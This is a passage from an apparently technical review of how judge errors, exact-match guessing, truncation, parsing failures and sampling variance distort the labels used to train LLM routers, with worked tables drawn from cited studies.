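Exact match doesn't have these biases, and it gives the same scores each time it is run on the same answers. But it gives credit for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of choosing the right letter. If the smaller model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing and the larger one 80%, random guessing on the rest raises their scores to 55% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. When only the larger model can answer a query without guessing, the smaller one still gets it right a quarter of the time, and the query is then labeled as one the smaller model can handle.

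Li ran into this problem when testing whether the two classifiers could choose between a cheap and a strong language model. Neither did better than chance. About 79% of the queries came from multiple-choice benchmarks, and most labels were based on a single attempt by each model, so Li calls whether the cheap model "solves" such a question "partly a coin toss". Nobody knows how accurate a router could be on those labels, so it's hard to say how much of the failure was due to the classifiers.

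Exact match checks only the letter of the chosen option, so it passes a medical answer that reaches the right letter through dangerous reasoning and fails a careful answer that gives the wrong letter through a slip in the last line. That is acceptable if the operator needs only the letter, but if a patient will read the explanation, exact match doesn't measure much of what makes the answer useful.

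An answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. In another of Li's tests, the classifiers had to choose a software tool for a request from a list of similar tools, and the key named only one correct choice. A language model then checked the lists and found another valid tool in 19.8% of the items. JEV scored 84.5% on all the items and 98.9% on those with only one valid tool, while LAYA scored 54.0% and 61.6%, so JEV's lead grew from about 30 points to 37. Li acknowledges that some of this difference may come from how the language model selected the items. Still, a key that rejects valid answers lowers the better model's score more, because that model gives more valid answers. If such a key were used to label a router's training data, escalation would look less useful than it is.

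### Errors and differences in criteria

When a judge and an answer key disagree, the judge has not necessarily made a mistake, because the two may be measuring different things. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, which is the abstract quality someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, which is how they measure it. One of its examples is a type of model that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. Many of these models use the expected cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but patients with poor access to care can be just as ill and cost less. The selection would therefore be unfair even if the cost figures were perfectly accurate. In one model that researchers analyzed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

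Jacobs and Wallach judge any measurement by its reliability, which is whether it gives similar results when repeated, and its validity, which is whether it captures the intended quality. Exact match is very reliable, but its validity depends on whether the final answer is all the operator cares about. People can also disagree about what the intended quality is. Jacobs and Wallach regard that as a debate about values and argue that people should have it openly instead of leaving it implicit in the mathematics.

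*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language model judges, defines measurement error as the difference between a score and the concept it is meant to represent, so we must say what a score should measure before we can call it an error. In the jacket example, a judge that gives the reasoning behind "$96" a 0.9 has made an error, because the rubric requires every step to be correct, but a judge that gives "$100" a total of 0.64 has followed the rubric. An operator who dislikes that total should change the rubric, because a better judge would only apply the same weights more faithfully.

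Garg and Sagtani's results include some disagreements that come from different criteria and others that appear to be judge errors. On MMLU, the judge passed fewer answers than exact match did for all four models. The judge was asked for answers that were complete as well as correct, which explains some of the difference, although many of the answers were also cut off. On MedQA, the judge passed some confident, well-written answers from the two largest models that gave the wrong letter. Because the rubric required correct answers, these are judge errors unless the key was wrong.

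Some answers have no single right rating, even after the operator has written down the criteria. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Suppose two lawyers must say whether an answer to the contract question is helpful, yes or no. The answer lists several missing clauses but gives no verdict. Both lawyers may think either rating is reasonable, yet one picks yes and the other no. An operator who saw only those ratings might blame one lawyer for carelessness.

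Guerdan and colleagues find that variation in human ratings can come from real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and being forced to choose one option. They recommend asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. If two lawyers each accept both yes and no, neither answer from the judge is an error. If both accept only no, a yes from the judge probably is. In the first case, there is little reason to label the smaller model's answer a clear pass or a clear failure when training a router. An intermediate score, such as 0.5, would keep that uncertainty in the training data.

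## How judge errors change the measured advantage of a larger model

A judge that gives pass-or-fail labels can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. The rates of these two errors determine how far the measured routing gain (the larger model's success rate minus the smaller one's) is from the true gain. The true gain is the difference under a standard the operator trusts, such as an answer key.

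### The judged pass rate

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly. Let *a* be the chance that the judge passes a right answer and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one. Right answers that pass make up *ap* of all the answers, and wrong answers that pass make up *b*(1 − *p*). Adding them gives the judged pass rate:

*J* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that the same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. In the paper's example, the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time, because the wrong answers it passes outnumber the right answers it fails, and it underrates any model above that level. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a judged pass rate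 of 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%, so the measured gain is 18 points when the true gain is 30.

If *a* and *b* are the same for both models, the judged gain is the true gain multiplied by *a* − *b*, which is 0.6 in this example. Both are probabilities, so *a* − *b* can't be more than 1, and these errors can shrink a gain but not enlarge it. They can reverse a gain only if the judge passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

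Shrinking every gain by the same factor does limited harm, because the queries that gain most from escalation still rank highest. But the factor can vary by subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For one judge, Mistral Large, *a* − *b* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen in mathematics, but only 0.14 and 0.18 in law. At these values, a true gain of ten points would be measured as four or five points in mathematics and less than two in law. A router trained on both subjects would learn to favor escalating mathematics questions, even if law questions benefited just as much.

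### When the error rates differ between models

A judge may also have different error rates for the two models. In the invented cases below, the smaller model is right 60% of the time and the larger one 80%, so the true gain is 20 percentage points.

| What the judge passes | Smaller model's pass rate | Larger model's pass rate | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from both models | 62% | 76% | 14 points |
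| The same, but 50% of the smaller model's wrong answers | 74% | 76% | 2 points |
| The same, but 70% of the larger model's wrong answers | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| The same, but only 70% of the larger model's right answers | 62% | 60% | −2 points |

The judged gain can now shrink, grow or reverse. When a model is accurate, its pass rate depends more on how often the judge fails right answers than on how often it passes wrong ones, because more of the answers are right. In the last row, changing *a* by 20 percentage points moves the larger model's pass rate by 16 points, while in the row above, changing *b* by 50 percentage points moves it by only 10.

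Fiedler found such a reversal in biology. The table shows the gap between the two models measured with the answer key and with each judge.

| Subject | Gemma's lead over Qwen by answer key | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 points | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

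Gemma 3 12B, the larger of the two models, was better at biology than Qwen, but both judges' labels put it more than 11 points behind. On a separate set of biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B passed 97.5% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also passed a larger share of Gemma 3's wrong answers (56.5%, compared with 44.7% of Qwen's), but not enough to make up the difference.

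Some of these failures may reflect a stricter standard than choosing the right letter. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final letter and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. A judge following those instructions should fail a model that chose the right letter after poor reasoning. An operator who needed only the right letter would still get labels that favored the wrong model.

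In the table's two nearly exact results, the judge misrated both models by similar amounts. Mistral Large overrated them in law, and Gemma 4 31B underrated them in engineering. Fiedler attributes the accurate gaps to luck. An operator who checked only the gap would have wrongly concluded that these judges were reliable.

A judge's error rate can differ between models even if the judge favors neither, because models make different kinds of mistakes. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of flaw in otherwise good answers and asked seven judges to pick the better answer in each pair. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% when the flaw was an omission, such as a missing qualification. The subset contained only items that at least one judge had got wrong, so these figures are lower than they would be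 on ordinary pairs. Still, a judge with this weakness would tend to pass more wrong answers from a model that leaves out caveats than from one that invents facts.

### MMLU and MedQA

In Garg and Sagtani's study, the measured gain from using a larger model was too small in one case and too large in another, although the judge and the four Gemma 4 models were the same. The table compares the judge's pass rates with exact-match scores on the two benchmarks that have answer keys.

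| Model | MMLU, exact match | MMLU, judge | MedQA, exact match | MedQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 53.2% | 42.4% | 42.9% | 38.1% |
| 4 billion | 62.1% | 47.3% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| 26 billion | 77.0% | 54.5% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| 31 billion | 82.1% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Gain, smallest to largest | 28.9 points | 15.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 |

The larger model looks 3.2 times as useful on medical questions as on MMLU when the judge scores the answers, but only 1.4 times as useful under exact match. A router trained on the judge's labels for both benchmarks would learn too large a difference between the two kinds of question.

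Exact match left out any answer from which the program couldn't extract a letter, while the judge scored every answer. On MMLU, this excluded 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. On MedQA, it excluded 5.2% and 0.6%. Depending on how many of the excluded answers were right, the exact-match gain could be from 18.7 to 36.5 points on MMLU and from 36.9 to 42.7 on MedQA. The judged gain is below the MMLU range and above the MedQA range, so the excluded answers can't explain the direction of the difference between the two metrics on either benchmark.

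#### Why the MMLU gain shrank

On MMLU, the judge's pass rate was about 11 points below the exact-match score for the smallest model and about 24 points below it for the largest. A judge with the same error rates for every model would also produce a wider gap for the largest model, because a model that gives more right answers has more that the judge can wrongly fail. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that the judge was harder on larger models.

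The results fit this explanation well. A straight line through the results for the smallest and largest models has a slope of 0.55 (15.9 divided by 28.9). The 4-billion-parameter model falls on the line, and the 26-billion-parameter model is one point below it. If *a* and *b* were the same for all four models, the judge would pass about 68% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones.

A good fit doesn't prove that the rates were equal, because the pass rates don't show which answers passed. The judge must have failed at least 29% of the largest model's right answers and 20% of the smallest model's. If it passed no wrong answers, those were the exact rates, and it was harder on the largest model. If it passed 13% of wrong answers from both, it was equally hard on the two. Garg and Sagtani could show whether the rates were equal by publishing how many right and wrong answers passed for each model.

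Results for two Llama models suggest that the judge's error rates differed between models. On the fitted line, even a perfect model would have a judged pass rate of only 68%, but the same judge passed 81.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to a sample of MMLU questions. It also passed 65.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, which on this line would correspond to 95% accuracy, far above that of the largest Gemma model. It is more likely that the judge passed a larger share of right answers from the Llama models than from the Gemma models, perhaps because the length limit cut off fewer of the Llama models' answers.

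Garg and Sagtani cite Llama's 81.0% to support their estimate that the best achievable score on MMLU is about 80 to 82%. However, the 81.0% is a judge's pass rate, while the estimate comes from exact match. The same judge passed only 58.3% of the answers from Gemma's largest model, when 82.1% were correct by exact match, so the agreement between Llama's pass rate and the estimate is weak evidence.

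#### Why the MedQA gain grew

On MedQA, the judged gain is 1.25 times the exact-match gain, so the judge's error rates must have differed between models. All of the excess comes from the step from the 4-billion- to the 26-billion-parameter model, where the judged gain is 33.6 points and the exact-match gain is 19.4. In the other two steps, the judged gain is slightly smaller.

The judge passed more answers from each of the two largest models than were right. It must therefore have passed at least 28% of the 26-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and 33% of the 31-billion-parameter model's, and more if it failed any right ones. It may also have failed a larger share of the smaller models' right answers, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if it passed a third of every model's wrong answers, it would have had to fail more than half of the smallest model's right ones.

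Garg and Sagtani attribute this to the judge rewarding the larger models' confident medical prose without the knowledge to check it. Other work on medical judges makes this plausible. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a research review, warns against mistaking fluency in medical language for understanding. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

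*BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with experts more directly. Eight models answered medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online, and both physicians and a judge (GPT-4.1 Mini) scored the answers on the same five-level scale. On questions in standard Bangla, the judge's average score was 22.6 points higher than the physicians' for GPT-5-Mini but only 5.5 points higher for Gemini-3-Flash. As a result, the judge scored GPT-5-Mini 4.3 points above Gemini-3-Flash, while the physicians scored it 12.7 points below.

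This happened even though the judge had a physician's answer to compare against. Ahmed and colleagues also blame fluent, confident writing, but they didn't test this by rewriting the answers in a plainer style. The physicians rated 200 responses in each language, which is only about 25 per model if the responses were evenly divided, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. GPT-5-Mini and the judge also come from the same company, but that can't be the only cause of the inflation, because the judge overrated Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 16.8 points and Qwen3-VL-8B by 17.6.

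A second possible explanation for the MedQA result is self-preference. The judge had the same weights as the 26-billion-parameter candidate, and the excess gain appears only when that candidate is part of the comparison. In the medical rankings of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher in a list of eight than the other judges ranked it, and the preference persisted without a scoring rubric.

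But the judge overrated the 31-billion-parameter model by 5.5 points, almost as much as it overrated the model that shared its weights (6.0 points). A preference for its own answers can't explain this, and neither can a general preference for the Gemma family, because the judge underrated the two smaller Gemma models.

The judge may instead have made the same mistakes as the largest model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different developers. A judge is likely to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judge would then pass a larger share of the 31-billion-parameter model's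 wrong answers than of the smallest model's, whatever their writing styles.

Kim and colleagues simulated judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. On MedQA, Garg and Sagtani's judge did the reverse, if it was about as accurate as the candidate with the same weights. Shared mistakes could explain why it passed so many of the largest model's wrong answers, but something else must have lowered the smaller models' scores, possibly the rubric's demand for complete answers.

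Some apparent self-preference may also come from shared mistakes or guesswork. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used a fairer test and found that, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods was due to the judges' uncertainty on questions they couldn't answer, and that the rest was real.

Shared weights probably inflated the MedQA gain only slightly. Persuasive prose and shared mistakes both better explain the result on the largest model, but the published totals aren't enough to separate their effects. Regrading the same answers with a judge from another model family would be a partial test, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this judge might make many of the same mistakes.

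### Comparing unsolved queries

Garg and Sagtani also compare the share of queries that count as unsolved under each metric. On MMLU, the share is 20.5% under the judge and about 17.9% as implied by exact match. On MedQA, the corresponding shares are 3.0% and about 16.7%. They conclude that the judge overstates the share of unsolvable queries on MMLU and understates it on MedQA.

The two sets of figures measure different things. The judge's figure is the share of queries on which all four models failed. The exact-match figure is 100% minus the largest model's accuracy, so it includes any queries that only smaller models got right. A fair comparison would calculate both figures for either the largest model alone or the whole pool.

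| Benchmark and metric | Largest model fails | All four models fail |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, judge | 41.7% | 20.5% |
| MMLU, exact match | 17.9% | Not reported |
| MedQA, judge | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| MedQA, exact match | 16.7% | Not reported |

For the largest model alone, the metrics differ by 23.8 points on MMLU, up from 2.6 in the original comparison, and by 5.5 points on MedQA, down from 13.7.

The missing figures must be lower than those for the largest model if any smaller model was right where the largest was wrong. On MMLU, that would widen the difference between the judge and exact match. On MedQA, we don't know whether the judge's figure is higher or lower than the exact-match figure. If the smaller models correctly answered most of the questions the largest model missed, fewer than 3.0% of queries could be unsolved under exact match, and the judge would then have overstated the share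 of unsolved queries.

In the paper's results, checking the judge against exact match raised the measured share of unsolved queries on MedQA from 3.0% to 16.7%. This contradicts the abstract, which says that the check consistently reduced that share. The study has no exact-match results for the other four datasets, so they provide no further evidence.

Even if exact match left few queries unsolved, the pool might not be able to answer the rest reliably. Li's warning about lucky guesses matters more for a pool than for a single model. If four models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time. Related models tend to choose the same wrong options, so the real figure would be lower, but some queries would still look solvable only because one model guessed correctly.

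### How many labels are wrong

The measured gain is an average, so very different sets of labels can produce the same gain. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 queries only the larger model is right, and that the models do equally well on the rest, so the true gain is 20 points. If the judge wrongly fails the larger model's answer on 50 of those 200 queries, and the smaller model's answer on 50 queries that both models got right, the measured gain is still 20 points, but 100 of the labels are wrong. Half of the wrong labels would train the router to keep hard queries on the smaller model, and the other half would train it to send easy queries to the larger one.

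The same uncertainty applies when a judge shrinks the gain. Take the MMLU results for the smallest and largest Gemma models, and assume the judge passed 68% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones from both. For simplicity, assume also that the smaller model was never right where the larger was wrong. Under a rule that escalates a query only if the larger model passes and the smaller one fails, 28.9% of queries should be labeled for the larger model.

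How many of them get that label depends partly on whether the judge's errors on the two answers are related. The table compares the case where the errors are independent with the case where the judge gives both answers the same verdict whenever both are right or both are wrong.

| Share of all queries | Independent errors | Same verdict on two right or two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled for the larger model | 17.1% | 17.1% |
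| Wrongly labeled for the larger model | 13.6% | 0% |
| Wrongly labeled for the smaller model | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| All wrong labels | 25.4% | 11.8% |
| Judged gain | 15.9 points | 15.9 points |

With independent errors, the judge assigns 30.7% of queries to the larger model, slightly more than it should, even though the measured gain has fallen by almost half. Nearly half of the queries it assigns there don't need the larger model. In the second case, the judge assigns too few queries to the larger model, but all of them belong there. The second case would give a router much better examples to learn from, but you couldn't tell that from the measured gain.

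To find out how many labels are wrong, an operator has to record which models passed each query according to the judge and which passed according to the answer key, then count how often the two give different labels. Even with a perfect judge, some labels would change if the models answered again. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* found that the winning model could change from one sample of answers to another on 64.5% of questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

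## Cut-off answers, unreadable formats and chance variation

A label can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the judge's standards. The model may reach its output limit before finishing the answer, the scoring program may fail to find the final answer in the text, or the model may succeed or fail by chance on its only attempt.

### Answers that run out of room

Operators usually cap the number of tokens a model may write, to limit cost and delay. An answer that reaches the cap stops there, often mid-sentence, which is called truncation. Garg and Sagtani allowed 256 tokens per answer for MMLU and 512 for MedQA, and 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers were truncated. In their limitations section, they attribute this to the 4,096-token limit on question and answer combined, but the average MMLU question has only 115 tokens, so the cap on answers is the more likely cause.

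Their figures show that exact match usually worked on answers cut off in mid-sentence, although they write that it fails on them. The program found no letter in about 9% of MMLU answers, averaged over the four models. Even if the cap cut off all of these, at least 86% of the truncated answers contained a readable letter. On MedQA, the same calculation gives at least 96%. The models presumably tended to give the letter before explaining it.

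The judge's rubric also required completeness, so an answer that starts with the right letter and stops halfway through the explanation passes exact match but can reasonably fail with the judge. Garg and Sagtani attribute the low judge scores on MMLU mainly to the judge grading reasoning and presentation, but some of the difference may come from the cap.

However, the judge passed some truncated answers, evidently treating them as complete. If it had failed them all, at most 35% of the MMLU answers could have passed, but the average pass rate was about 51%. It must therefore have passed at least 24% of the truncated answers on MMLU and, by the same reasoning, at least 39% on MedQA.

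Judges also differ in how they treat truncation. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score feedback that small models wrote for dental hygiene students. The paper compares 35 truncated answers with 365 others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the truncated answers an average of 0.27 for following instructions, against 0.96 for the rest. Granite-4.2-30B rated the two groups almost equally relevant (0.98 and 0.99) and equally correct (0.94). GPT-6.1 Sol scored the truncated answers slightly higher on completeness. The sample is small and all 35 answers came from versions of one model, but an operator can't assume that a judge will notice truncation.

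Truncation changes the measured routing gain most when it affects one model more than the other. Suppose the smaller model is correct 60% of the time and the larger one 80%, and the judge marks every truncated answer wrong. If the length cap cuts off half of each model's correct answers, the pass rates are 30% and 40%, and the measured gain falls from 20 points to 10. If it cuts off a fifth of the smaller model's correct answers and three fifths of the larger one's, the pass rates are 48% and 32%, and the smaller model looks better.

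Garg and Sagtani suggest that the caps hurt their smaller models most, because the smallest model wrote more tokens than the largest on programming tasks. But output length on programming tasks is a poor guide to output length on multiple-choice questions, and the paper doesn't give truncation rates for each model.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a simple way to estimate how much truncation lowers a model's pass rate, which is to multiply the share of truncated answers by the difference in pass rate between complete and truncated answers. If a cap cuts off 65% of a model's answers, and those pass 20 points less often than the rest, truncation could be lowering the model's pass rate by about 13 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because harder questions tend to produce longer answers and would be failed more often anyway.

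Raising the token cap doesn't always help. The largest effect in that paper came from a model that got stuck producing garbled characters. Similarly, nearly all the truncated answers in DeShong and colleagues' study contained finished feedback followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text. A low score is fair in such cases because the model would waste any extra tokens.

Garg and Sagtani recommend caps that cut off fewer than 5% of answers. That is sensible for measuring what the models can do, but if the finished service will use a tighter cap, the operator should label the training queries under that cap too, because users will receive the truncated answers.

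### Answers the program can't read

Exact match depends on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text, a step called parsing. A model that writes "the second option seems best" may be right, but a program looking for a letter won't find one.

Garg and Sagtani left unreadable answers out of their exact-match scores, but *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and answers, counts them as wrong. Under that rule, Garg and Sagtani's gain from the smallest model to the largest would be 31.1 points instead of 28.9 on MMLU, and 42.1 instead of 40.4 on MedQA. These differences are modest, but the rule can also change individual labels. If only the smaller model's answer is unreadable, the query may be labeled for the larger model even though both were right, which trains the router to choose a more expensive model for its tidier formatting.

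The smallest Gemma model had the most parse failures, but smaller models don't always fail more often. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a small trained model as a replacement for such programs, parsing failed on 9.0% of MMLU answers from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 21.8% from one with 3 billion. On a contract-reading task in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), 13.2% of answers from the commercial model Haiku were unreadable, compared with 0.1% from Llama-3.2-3B. An operator who counted those answers as wrong could underestimate Haiku's accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

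The failure rate also depends heavily on the setup. In *CAVEWOMAN*, the parser could read only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's answers to science and mathematics questions from MMLU, but 88% when the answers were shorter. Part of the apparent improvement in accuracy therefore came from the parser reading more of the answers. Garg and Sagtani used the same model as their 4-billion-parameter candidate and could read 90% of its MMLU answers. The two sets of questions differ, but the prompt, the cap and the parser probably explain much of the gap. *CAVEWOMAN* doesn't report accuracy gains when the parser could read fewer than 95% of the original answers, and none of Garg and Sagtani's four models reached 95% on MMLU.

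Multiple-choice questions can also be scored by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) did in *CleanScore*. This avoids parse failures, but some providers don't supply the probabilities, and the score may not match the written answer that a user would see.

Garg and Sagtani present truncation and format problems as separate sources of error, but they say that most of the unreadable MMLU answers were truncated, so those answers fall into both categories. Truncated answers with a readable letter can also fall into their third category, disagreement between the judge and exact match.

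This overlap makes their overall estimate hard to interpret. They estimate the distortion in the routing gain at 10.3 to 13 points, then raise it to 13 to 17 "when truncation effects are included", without showing how they calculated the increase. Truncation had already affected the scores behind the first estimate, so the increase may count it twice. A clearer breakdown would first separate complete answers from truncated ones, then count the readable and unreadable answers in each group.

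### Labels from a single attempt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Garg and Sagtani avoided this variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. But a single answer still can't show whether the model would have succeeded if the user had worded the question slightly differently.

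DARS (distribution-aware routing supervision) builds labels from many attempts. The finding that the winning model could change on 64.5% of MATH-500 questions comes from tests of this method. The researchers took 200 training queries from each of three datasets and had a language model reword each query five times. Six models then answered every version five times, giving 25 answers per model for each query. The researchers scored the answers against known solutions instead of using a judge. The prompts asked for a line marked "Final Answer", and the program could read more than 99.8% of the answers, so parse failures had almost no effect.

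The 64.5% is the share of questions on which more than one model won at least once in the 25 rounds, not the share of ordinary labels that are wrong. Even if one model won 98% of the time on every question, another model would win at least once in 25 independent rounds on about 40% of questions. The winner also depends slightly on cost, which varies with the length of each answer, so when two models are both right, the winner may change only because one wrote a shorter answer this time. An operator can find out how many single-attempt labels are wrong by counting how often they differ from the label based on all the attempts.

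DARS gives each model a risk-adjusted score for each query:

*U* = *q* − *λc* − *βs*

Here *q* is the model's average quality score, *c* is its average cost, and *s* is the standard deviation of its quality scores. The researchers set *λ* to 0.05 and *β* to 0.2. Ignoring cost, a model that is right on all 25 attempts scores 1. One that is right on 20 has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The penalty for variation widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, which makes it easier to justify paying more for the reliable model.

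Labels made this way improved the results in 40 of 42 comparisons across seven kinds of router, three datasets and two ways of testing. The average improvement was 0.018 on a scale where a free model that is always right would score 1. The researchers also tested the sources of variation separately for one router. Its average score was 0.612 with single-attempt labels, 0.625 with repeated answers to the original wording, 0.632 with reworded queries, and 0.648 with the full method. Wording seems to matter at least as much as random sampling, so greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem.

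To measure how much chance affects the finished router, the researchers trained routers on 100 different random selections of one answer per model and query. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the standard deviation of the results was between 0.016 and 0.025 for the four designs with published figures. For those designs, switching to DARS changed the result by between −0.016 and +0.037, so the benefit was often no larger than the variation caused by randomly selecting answers.

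DARS also used 25 times as many answers from the same 200 queries. An operator could have spent the same money labeling many more queries once each, and the comparison doesn't show which approach would have produced the better router. Nine answers per model worked nearly as well as 25, though, so the full 25 may not be necessary.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) is evidence that much of the potential gain from routing isn't due to luck. It collected ten answers from each of nine models on 5,000 queries and counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were correct. An oracle, which picks a successful model whenever there is one, scored 82.7% with single answers and about the same with the majority vote. The best real router scored 68.4%. This is consistent with the DARS results, because individual labels can change a lot while the number of queries that at least one model can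 answer stays about the same.

Chance matters more when the models are closely matched. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) used 30 answers from each model per problem. For one pair of models, picking the model with the higher success rate on each problem would have gained an estimated 0.58 points over always using the model that was better overall. But an oracle based on one answer from each model scored from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which answers were used.

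*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) explains that such an oracle picks a model after seeing the answers, while a router has to pick one beforehand. In the earlier example of four models guessing on a four-option question, the oracle would be right 68% of the time, but a router would be right only 25%.

### What repetition can't fix

More attempts average out luck but don't remove a consistent bias in the judge. For example, the smaller model might be right 60% of the time on some type of query, and the larger one 90%. If the judge's only mistake is to fail curt answers, and a third of the larger model's right answers are curt but none of the smaller model's are, both models have a judged pass rate of 60%. The judged gain from using the larger model is then zero, although the true gain is 30 points.

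| Answers from each model | True gain | Average judged gain | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 0 | 69 points |
| 25 | 30 points | 0 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 30 points | 0 | 2 points |

With 1,000 answers from each model, the operator would be almost certain that escalation gains nothing, and would be wrong.

Running the same judge again doesn't help much either. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, different judges' scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much as one judge's scores over ten runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging nine votes reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.05 independent votes.

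Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of error. If one randomly chosen judge scores *m* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of a model's average score is

(*A* + *B*/*m* + *E*/*m*)/*n* + *G*

*A* is the variation between questions, *B* the variation between answers to the same question, *E* the remaining noise, and *G* the variation between judges. Adding questions reduces the first part, and adding answers reduces some of it, but neither affects *G*. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench's 80 questions, with one answer to each, the first part is 0.04 and *G* is 0.95.

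A judge's strictness cancels out of the routing gain only if the judge is equally strict with both models, and judges often aren't. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, Qwen 2.5 7B as judge gave itself and Gemini 3 Flash the same average score, 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 8.68 and Qwen 5.99. Qwen's scores therefore show no benefit from using Gemini, while Claude's show a benefit of 2.69 points. Asking more questions would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

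Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating several judges across the questions. This cancels each judge's average deviation from the group, at no extra cost if the judges cost the same to use. Any bias that all the judges share remains in the scores.

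## What routers learn from skewed labels

Even accurate labels can produce a useless router if most of them are for the same model. In Garg and Sagtani's training data, 79.3% of the labels are for the smallest model. A router that always picks that model, whatever the query, therefore matches 79.3% of the labels.

A router trained as a classifier estimates the probability of each label for a query and picks the most probable one. In this data, the smallest model's label is about 8 times as common as the 4-billion-parameter model's and 19 times as common as the largest model's. The classifier would therefore choose the largest model only if the query's wording favored it over the smallest by more than about 19 to 1. If the wording gives only weak clues, always choosing the smallest model is the most accurate policy.

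Agreement with the labels is a poor measure of a router. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine 80 easy queries and 20 hard ones, with a smaller model that answers only the easy ones correctly and a larger model that is always right. A router that sends 70 easy and 10 hard queries to the smaller model matches 80% of the labels, and users get 90 right answers. By the same arithmetic, a router that sends everything to the smaller model also matches 80% of the labels, but users get only 80 right answers.

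### Three routers that almost never escalated

Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 Alpaca queries and tested them on another 3,000. Two, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 13 simple features, such as the query's length, its punctuation and whether it contained a question word. The third was DistilBERT, a small language model that reads the query's text. The table also includes a fourth classifier, which gave more weight to the rare labels. Recall is the share of queries labeled with a given model that the router sent to that model.

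| Router | Labels matched | Recall, 4 billion | Recall, 26 billion | Recall, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 79.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 79.27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | 79.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 79.40% | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Balanced classifier | 41.6% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

DistilBERT's 3.6% is about seven queries. The paper also reports that the router chose too small a model in 621 cases and too large a model in one. These counts fit the logistic regression, and the 621 cases are all the test queries labeled with a larger model (20.7% of 3,000).

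These disagreements with the labels don't always mean worse answers. About 300 of the 621 labels name the 4-billion-parameter model, which passed no more Alpaca queries overall than the smallest model.

### Skewed labels or weak clues

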